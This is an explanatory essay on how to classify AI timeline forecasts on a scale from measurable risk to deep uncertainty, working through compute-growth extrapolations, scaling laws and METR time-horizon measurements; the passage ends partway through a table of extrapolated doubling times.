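# AI Timelines: Risk, Scenario Uncertainty or Deep Uncertainty?

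## The scale from risk to deep uncertainty and five questions about AI timelines

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as doing most jobs as well as people do. Researchers, AI companies, government bodies and amateur forecasters all publish timelines, and planners rely on them to decide how soon to write a law, retrain a workforce or tighten security at a laboratory.

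*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research institute RAND, found that expert forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) shifted over five years from around mid-century towards the near term. AGI is a contested term for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. By early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power lay in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers had produced a median of 2047 for a related milestone, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

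That spread has two possible explanations, which call for different kinds of planning. The forecasters may all be estimating the same thing from partial evidence. If so, a careful person can pool what they know into a probability for each year, much as an insurer does for fires. Or they may have different pictures of how AI develops, and sometimes different events in mind. In that case, a single probability hides these differences, which are what a planner most needs to know. Economists and policy analysts have argued over the same distinction in other fields for a century.

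### Knight on risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* to explain why firms earn profit, since perfect competition ought to remove it. He objected to some economists' view that profit rewards risk-taking, because firms can treat measurable risks as an ordinary cost. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting every year, so they add the loss to the price. An insurer who covers thousands of buildings can predict fire losses in a similar way, though the owner of one building cannot. A hazard that somebody can measure is, in Knight's words, "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He used "risk" for measurable hazards and "uncertainty" for those that nobody can measure, and he traced profit to uncertainty.

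He also sorted probabilities by where they come from. We can calculate the chance that a perfect die will show a six without throwing it. The chance of a fire has to come from records of what share of similar buildings burned. Knight added that relying on this share requires a prior judgement that the remaining differences between buildings are due to chance. He called the third kind estimates. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his works judges how it will turn out and how far to trust that judgement, but he has no set of similar cases to count.

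Knight pointed out that an estimate is expressed as a fraction, just as a real probability is. A 30% chance of AGI by some year therefore looks the same as a 30% chance of a house fire over the life of a mortgage, and readers can't tell from the figure alone what it is based on.

Knight would not have classed AGI as uncertainty merely because it will arrive only once. In his view, the uniqueness of an event does not matter if somebody can calculate a real probability for it, though people rarely can for unique events. He also thought that every event can be compared with others to some degree. One can always build a class of cases by loosening the standard of similarity (to include all factory extensions, say, or all predicted technologies), or by collecting the same person's past judgements and counting how often they came true. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* therefore has "all gradations"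 between a uniform group of insurable hazards and a judgement unlike any other.

He conceded that someone facing a single isolated decision will act on the odds as they see them, and that for that decision it makes no practical difference whether anyone could have measured those odds. People who think a wide probability distribution is all a planner needs can build their argument on this concession.

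### From two categories to a graded scale

Policy analysts later adopted the gradations. The encyclopedia entry *Deep Uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) places five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. The levels differ in what people know about the future state of the world, the model of the system, the outcomes, and the weight that different people put on those outcomes.

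| Level | What people can say about the future | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A clear enough future | One forecast, which they check by nudging its inputs | Risk |
| 2. Alternate futures with probabilities | A forecast with an interval, or several futures with odds | Risk |
| 3. Alternate futures with ranking | A few futures in order of likelihood, without odds | Scenario uncertainty |
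| 4. Multiplicity of futures | Many plausible futures, in no order that they know or agree on | Deep uncertainty |
| 5. Unknown future | Only that they do not know | Deep uncertainty |

The three positions in the right-hand column are a simplification, and different papers draw the lines between levels in different places. Later versions of the scale drop the ranked level, and their third level is a limited set of plausible futures to which nobody can attach probabilities. From here on, "scenario uncertainty" has that meaning. Writers also disagree about where subjective probabilities belong on the scale. Walker and colleagues report that the policy analyst Edward Quade counted them as ordinary statistical uncertainty and kept the term "real uncertainty" for the future state of the world and what other actors will choose to do. Other actors' choices matter for AI timelines because arrival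 dates depend partly on what companies decide to spend and what governments decide to allow.

The standard definition of the far end comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. In their account deep uncertainty is the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of:

- the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another
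- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models
- how to value the outcomes, that is, which futures are better than which

The definition covers both ignorance and disagreement, so confident experts who contradict one another are in deep uncertainty just as much as people who don't know. Its conditions are joined by "and/or", so meeting one is enough. RAND's current summary page, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps both parts of this wording.

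Lempert and colleagues were writing about policy over 25, 50 or 100 years, where later generations will make many of the decisions that shape the result. They recommended looking for actions that do reasonably well across a great many futures instead of trying to predict the future. Under risk, by contrast, a planner can choose the action that does best on average. Some questions about AI will be answered within two years, so a definition of deep uncertainty made for such long periods may not fit them.

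Life insurance is an example from the risk end of the scale. An insurer with a million customers cannot tell which of them will die next year, but it can use tables of past deaths by age to estimate the total closely. Other insurers with the same tables get nearly the same total, and death certificates confirm who died. A pandemic can make the estimate wrong, so even life insurance is a case of risk only while conditions stay stable.

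A close national election is a reasonable case of scenario uncertainty. Everyone can list the few possible winners, and the law settles who has won. Forecasters who read the same polls still publish different odds, because they differ about how far the polls may be off this time. (Where polls have a long record one could argue for moving the case towards risk.)

The climate of 2100 belongs at the deep-uncertainty end of the scale, though parts of the question are closer to risk. For a given path of emissions, climate scientists publish probability ranges for the resulting warming. The path itself depends on politics, technology and growth over most of a century, and specialists disagree about whether to assign probabilities to the paths at all. Some hold that nobody can derive reliable ones, while others reply that without them lay readers will make up worse ones. People also weigh a loss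 in Bangladesh against a cost in Europe differently, so all three legs apply. One subject can therefore include questions near the risk end and others far from it, and AI may be like that too.

### Three tests

To place a question about AI on the scale, one can put three tests to it.

1. Do informed people agree on the model, meaning the account of what drives the quantity and how?
2. Do they agree on the probabilities?
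3. Is the outcome defined well enough that people could agree it had happened?

The first two questions come directly from the first two parts of Lempert's definition of deep uncertainty. The third adapts his third part, replacing disagreement over values with disagreement over what counts as AGI's arrival. Two people can agree on when AGI will arrive even if one hopes for it and the other dreads it. But if they disagree about what counts as arrival, no date can show whose forecast was right. Disagreement over values matters again once someone has to act on the date.

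Taken literally, Lempert's definition makes a question deeply uncertain when people dispute only the probabilities, so the election would qualify. That seems too broad to be useful here. A more workable rule is to class a question as scenario uncertainty if it fails only the second test, where people can still list the few ways things might go, and to keep "deep" for questions where the model itself is disputed or unknown. A question that fails the third test has a different problem, because several questions share one name until somebody writes down a definition.

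Passing a test is a matter of degree. A probability needs good grounds as well as broad support, because agreement is limited evidence that it is right. Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in a model of the economy he had trusted for forty years.

Some disagreement would also remain if everyone used the same definitions. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent dispute over AGI to different definitions, but they found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Resolving the third test would therefore leave the first two unresolved.

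### Five questions

"When will advanced AI arrive?" is too loose to test. Five narrower questions cover most of what people mean by it.

1. *How much compute will the largest training run of 2028 use?* Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's chips perform while they fit a model to its data. The answer is a plain number, though outsiders often have to estimate it because developers do not always publish it.
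2. *What will the 80% time horizon of the best AI system be at the end of 2027?* A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system with an 80% horizon of one hour finishes hour-long tasks about four times in five. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements.
3. *When will the automated coder arrive?* The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this name for the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so an observer would have to infer the answer.
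4. *When will AGI arrive, on a stated definition?* Sarma and colleagues mean by AGI systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The survey with the 2047 median concerned high-level machine intelligence, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Most" and "every" could be years apart.
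5. *When will full automation of labour arrive?* In the same survey this is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2116, which is 69 years after the median for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues take the milestone to require economic deployment as well as capability, which is more than the word "could" requires, so careful readers can differ even over a written definition.

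The compute and time-horizon questions are about how large a quantity will be on a fixed date, while the other three are about when a milestone will be reached. Quoting a single figure does the most harm when that figure is a date.

### Medians, intervals and lopsided forecasts

A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Her 80% interval runs from her 10% date to her 90% date, which are defined the same way. Newspapers usually report the median without the interval.

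That would do little harm if the chances fell away evenly on both sides, but for arrival dates they rarely do. A milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than tomorrow, but it can be delayed by decades. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster puts her median at the start of 2033, six years away, and thinks the wait could be shorter or longer by a factor of four. Her 80% interval then runs from the middle of 2028 to the start of 2051. If her probabilities follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), the most likely arrival date is in late 2028 and the average is in late 2037. So 2028, 2033 and 2037 are all valid one-year summaries of the same belief. The chance that the milestone arrives during 2033 itself is about 6%.

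A second forecaster with the same median but an interval from 2031 to 2036 would get the same headline. The two forecasts are very different for an official who must decide whether to have emergency powers ready by the middle of 2028, because only the first forecaster gives the milestone a one-in-ten chance of arriving by then.

Some forecasters also think a milestone may never be reached. If they assign any probability to "never", the average date is not finite, but the median is still finite if that probability is below half. A published median may include that possibility or assume the milestone will be reached, so it is worth checking which.

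The questions about quantities have a similar problem, because compute and time horizons grow by multiplication and so do errors in forecasting them. If a forecast could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true value could be much further above the central figure than below it.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the interval is reliable. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are sound, about eight in ten of them should contain the true value. We can check this by waiting for her forecasts to resolve and counting how many did. Knight suggested much the same thing when he wrote of grouping the decisions of one person. Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed for such a count.

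## Compute trends and scaling laws

The strongest argument for treating some AI timelines as a matter of risk is that computing power has grown along a fairly steady trend for years, and we know from other technologies how far such trends tend to stray. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made thousands of forecasts of prices already on record for manufactured goods and measured how far each one missed. AGI forecasting has no comparable record of errors. Sarma and colleagues call the infrastructure of AGI forecasting immature, but they still single out compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws as inputs with genuine predictive signal.

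### How a trend becomes a probability

Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They assumed that the logarithm of each cost changes every year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the drift (the average yearly change) and $n_t$ is the shock, whose typical size is $K$. This is a random walk with drift. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks add up and forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. A straight line fitted to the data instead implies that the cost will return to the line after a bad year.

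The forecaster estimates $\mu$ and $K$ from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends the drift $\tau$ years ahead. Her expected squared error, in units of $K^2$, is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ inside the brackets comes from future shocks and would remain even if she knew the drift exactly. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from her error in estimating the drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. It exceeds the shock term once the forecast covers more years than her data. The fraction in front accounts for the fact that she also estimated $K$. It equals 2 when $m$ is 5 and approaches 1 as $m$ grows.

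Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. Starting from past years, they fitted the model to only the five preceding yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, seemingly because shocks persist, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. When they added a single correlation parameter to allow for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon, though they had tuned the parameter on those same errors.

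After adjustment for each technology's volatility, the forecast errors for transistors and polystyrene fell close to one curve. A planner with a short record for one technology can therefore use the errors from all 53 to estimate how reliable a forecast is. Knight allowed for loosely matched classes of this kind. Some of the 53 trends broke, and the hindcasts include those breaks, so the error curve already reflects their average effect. Farmer and Lafond demonstrated the method on solar panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Using data up to 2013, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

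The record may be somewhat flattering. It excludes 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, and a forecaster at the time might not have known to exclude them. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Adding information about what drives a trend does not seem to help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based only on the passage of time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and the production-based ones were only slightly better. When one method missed by a lot, the other usually missed in the same direction.

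### The measured growth in compute

The most widely used public estimates of AI compute come from the research institute Epoch AI. According to its *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing roughly 10,000 times in total. A summary of the institute's findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the annual growth rate and lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

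Outsiders estimate most of these numbers by multiplying the speed of a developer's chips by the number of chips and the length of the training run, then subtracting an allowance for idle capacity. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the three factors and found that chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of training runs 1.53x. Together these imply growth of about 3.6x a year, while a direct fit to training compute in the same data gave about 4.2x. The two results differ because many models lack data on at least one of the three factors.

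OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from the power capacity of its data centres, which the company disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You used chips' power ratings and a guess at OpenAI's mix of chip models to estimate that the capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip that serves as the common unit). A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending and plausible hourly prices, was broadly similar.

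Cluster size and spending have grown quickly too. The capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the largest sites draw nearly a gigawatt. The cost of a frontier training run has risen 3.5x a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved about 1.49x a year since 2023. Together these imply that training compute grows about 5.2x a year, which is consistent with the compute estimate. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

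### A forecast from one to five years ahead

Given some assumptions, one can use a growth rate and an error formula to answer the first of the five timeline questions, on the largest training run of 2028, following Farmer and Lafond's method.

- The starting point is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The drift is 5x a year, with five yearly changes behind it ($m = 5$).
- The typical yearly shock $K$ is 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, which puts growth in an ordinary year between about 3.7x and 6.7x. This is a guess. It makes the growth rate about as uncertain as Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x.
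- Squared errors are twice as large as the plain formula gives, as in the hindcasts.
- Compute behaves like the technologies in the sample. Farmer and Lafond tested unit costs, whereas the growth of training compute since 2010 has come mostly from higher spending, which companies can stop.

The 80% band then extends on either side of the central forecast by a factor of $e^{1.53K\sqrt{2(\tau+\tau^2/m)}}$. The 1.53 comes from the Student distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution and applies when $K$ is estimated from few data points.

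| Years ahead | Central forecast (FLOP) | Factor either way | 80% band (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mid-2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ to 5.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 (mid-2027) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.0 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ to 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 3 (mid-2028) | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 4.2 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ to 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 4 (mid-2029) | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 5.7 | 5.5 × 10²⁸ to 1.8 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 (mid-2030) | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 7.8 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ to 1.2 × 10³¹ |

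The top of the band is about four times the bottom after one year and about sixty times the bottom after five. Planners can still use a band this wide, since it implies that the largest training run of 2028 will probably use between 30 and 500 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

Farmer and Lafond estimate drift from only the first and last points of the record. Applied to GPT-3 in May 2020 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) and Grok 4, their method gives growth of 4.3x a year and lowers the central forecast for 2028 to 3.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The guess for $K$ matters much more. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also improved more erratically, and one of the curves that Farmer and Lafond fitted to this pattern would give $K$ of about 0.7 for something that grows 5x a year. With that value, the band would extend by a factor of about 28 either way after three years and 120 after five, which would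 make it close to useless. No technology in their sample improved as fast as training compute has grown, so we don't know whether the pattern holds at that speed. The narrower band assumes that compute grows unusually steadily for something growing so fast.

### Limits before 2030

Trend formulas leave out observable facts about data-centre construction. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so the sites that will host the largest runs of early 2028 are already under construction or in planning. Epoch AI expects the largest of them, Meta's Hyperion, to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and a training run achieves a third of that, Hyperion could supply about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months, or 4 × 10²⁸ in a year. Both figures are inside the table's band for 2028 but below its centre. Larger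 runs are possible, because developers can use several sites or less precise arithmetic, but the upper half of the band looks less likely than the lower half.

Evidence on physical limits narrows the 2030 band further. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that runs of around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the bottom of that band, are likely to be possible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the next. Larger runs would require new power plants, a large expansion of chip production and fast networks between distant data centres. In an April 2025 paper, Epoch AI extended the trend in AI supercomputers and found that the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Today's largest sites have about a ninth of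 that power.

Training time also limits compute growth. Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that on current trends they would last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Few developers would want to wait longer than a year for a model. Without longer runs, growth would have to come from faster chips and more of them, which together have contributed only about 2.4x a year.

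Money may also run short. By You's estimates, OpenAI quadrupled its computing power each year through 2025 while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world total at the end of 2025. If their share keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years, after which they can grow only as fast as global chip production. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. To keep up 4x growth from there, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. You called the trend unsustainable unless the world "fundamentally changes soon". Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed from roughly 6x a year in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024.

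By contrast, others at Epoch AI argued in *AI in 2030* that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all stay on trend until 2030. They listed the most credible causes of a departure from trend as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed things up. The two views are compatible if the trend lasts for a few more years and then bends. Forecasters can't infer the date of the bend from the historical record, since it depends on decisions by investors and governments that have no close precedent at this scale.

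### Where the series has already broken

The growth rate of training compute has changed several times. Epoch AI found in 2024 that growth among the ten largest models at any time had slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems with unusually heavy training, lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. Training compute for notable language models had grown 9.5x a year since 2017, but growth for the largest of them slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the rest of the field. These changes were not disastrous for forecasters, but they are easier to see now than they would have been at the time.

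The institute also tested its rate on past models. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming growth of 4x to 5x a year, it projected 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra's. These ranges contain its estimates of what the two models used, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, but the rate came from data that included both models. A fairer test uses only the data available in mid-2020, which supported growth rates from 3.2x a year (all notable models) to 6.9x (the frontier). At those rates, the forecast for GPT-4 would have run from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵. That range contains the estimate for GPT-4, but it spans a factor of nine for a forecast less than three years ahead.

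Each generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 broke this pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out that continuing it would have taken around 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute in post-training, the next phase, and competition left it too little time to apply the new method at GPT-4.5's scale.

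GPT-5 showed that the best model need not come from the largest training run, but it did not end the growth of the largest runs, which the question about 2028 concerns. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have multiplied it by more than fifty. A forecast that applied this trend to the best model rather than the largest run would have been far too high.

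Since then, less information about training compute has been public. Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and in July it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, the main public clue is a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by PC Gamer, that developers used 100,000 Nvidia chips to train it. If those chips performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at a third of their peak for 90 days, the total is about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they were two and a half times as fast and ran for 180 days at the same utilization, it is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so Huang's number is consistent with totals that differ by a factor of five. A 2028 forecast will be hard to score if companies continue to disclose this little.

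It is also somewhat unclear what to count as a model's training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, the smaller model's total may or may not include the larger model's compute. Final training runs account for only a minority of research and development compute spending, according to a March 2026 item on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. A careful forecaster would therefore state whether her number covers only the final run.

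### Scaling laws

Forecasters are interested in compute because models have improved as it has grown. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from greater scale. Scaling laws are attempts to quantify this relationship. They predict a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next.

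Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a power law in compute, provided that the developer chose the best model size for each budget:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Tenfold compute multiplies this loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that the earlier recipe had made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. They fitted more than 400 models to a formula with the number of parameters $N$ and of training tokens $D$:

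$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The compute for such a run is about $6ND$ FLOP. The 1.69 is a floor that scaling cannot lower, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. Suppose a developer increases training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly from half of GPT-4's to a fifth of Grok 4's, and splits it optimally between model size and data in both cases. The loss above the floor falls by about 30%, from 0.155 to 0.109, but the total loss falls by only 2.5%, from 1.845 to 1.799. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens rises from 15.8% to 16.5%.

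This calculation extrapolates well beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, which had at most about 16 billion parameters, so its exact figures are not very reliable. The shape of the curve did hold up, which was very useful to investors because a company could train a few small models, fit the curve and predict fairly well the loss of a model that would cost a hundred times as much. Predicting loss comes closer to Knight's idea of measurable risk than most other questions in AI forecasting.

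### What has changed since 2022

Both formulas describe pre-training, which until September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute as post-training, the stage that follows it. That ratio changed with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. In its post on GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. As a rough illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. The estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

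The institute also thought that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with the rest of the training budget in little more than a year. If that was right, the gains from increasing post-training alone would run out around the end of 2026. Developers would then have to scale the whole budget again, and compute would become a better guide to performance than it has been since 2024.

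A reasoning model's performance now depends on compute at run time as well as in training. The model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when allowed more of them. Power demand for AI splits roughly equally between training, experiments and running finished models, according to Epoch AI. In the year to November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while raw compute capacity grew 2.6x, so efficiency gains accounted for much of the increase.

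These gains are called algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in compute, the central estimate gives 30x growth a year in "effective compute", and the ends of the range give 5x and 250x. Over three years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 125 at the low end and more than 15 million at the high end. Even if the exact size of the largest training run of 2028 were known, effective compute would still be uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

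Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, shows the effect of the shift to reasoning models. Since September 2024 its frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning advanced by 6. Epoch fits a single 5x trend to training compute across the whole period since 2020, so capability growth more than doubled with no matching jump in training compute, the quantity that is easiest to forecast.

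### From a lower loss to a dated capability

Even with the exact loss curve for the next ten years, a forecaster would struggle to say when a model will be able to do a task such as maintaining a large piece of software. The loss averages over every token in a huge body of text, most of which has nothing to do with software. A rise from 15.8% to 16.5% in the average probability assigned to the correct token could come from better spelling of rare names or from better reasoning.

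Small gains in accuracy can also produce large jumps in performance on long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent, then a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs. At 99.9% a step, it finishes 90%. Such a small improvement per step could easily go unnoticed in the average loss.

The flatness of the curve makes this worse for predicting dates. Suppose we knew that a capability appears at a certain loss, but not whether the threshold was 1.80 or 1.75. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model needs about 50 times more compute to reach the lower figure, which takes two and a half years at 5x a year. The two thresholds differ by less than 3%, and forecasters don't know the threshold for any capability nearly that precisely. They have to establish the link to capability in another way, either by assumption, as models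 that convert compute into arrival dates do, or by directly testing how long a task an AI system can complete.

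## Measurements of task length

METR tests this directly and plots each new AI system's time horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, and many forecasters extend that line to tasks that take people months or years. The second timeline question asks what the 80% time horizon will be at the end of 2027. Answering it requires reliable measurements and a reason to expect the trend to continue, but the measurements have become less reliable as the systems have improved.

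### How METR measures a time horizon

A rise from 60% to 70% on a benchmark doesn't tell a manager which jobs she can hand to a machine. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a more familiar unit, the time that people need for the same work. METR still follows their method, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes:

1. METR assembles tasks from software engineering and AI research whose results a program can check. The original suite ran from tasks of one second to tasks of 16 hours.
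2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. Where nobody has done a task, METR estimates the time.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times. It works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results.
4. For each model, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of human time.
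5. The task length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% horizon, and the length at which it passes through 80% is its 80% horizon.
6. METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out, plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step can be written as

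$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, METR's figures were about 16 hours at 50% and a little over 3 hours at 80%, which makes $\beta$ about 0.85. On that curve the model would finish about 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of forty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only a fifth of its 50% horizon because success falls off so slowly.

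The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how difficult tasks are for people, not how long the model works. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two working days, because the tasks are a particular selection from software and research, and at the 50% horizon the model fails half the tasks of that length.

### The series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The first five rows of the table come from that release. Opus 4.6 came out a few days later, and METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March.

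| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 to 3 h 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 | 1 h 57 to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 | 2 h 50 to 12 h 09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
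| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew by a factor of more than 250 in three years, so an error of a factor of two or three in any one value does little to change the general picture, though it matters more for estimating a date. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, well inside its uncertainty interval, and would delay any extrapolated date by about six weeks if horizons double every 131 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and does not take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally.

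On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). Because the new suite relies mostly on estimated human times, its values are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

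### Which line to extend

In its January release, METR gave three doubling times: 196 days when fitted to the full series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice among them hardly affects a forecast for next month but greatly affects one for a distant milestone. From Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon must double 3.8 times to reach one work-month (167 hours) and 7.4 times to reach one work-year (2,000 hours).

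| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | One work-month | One work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

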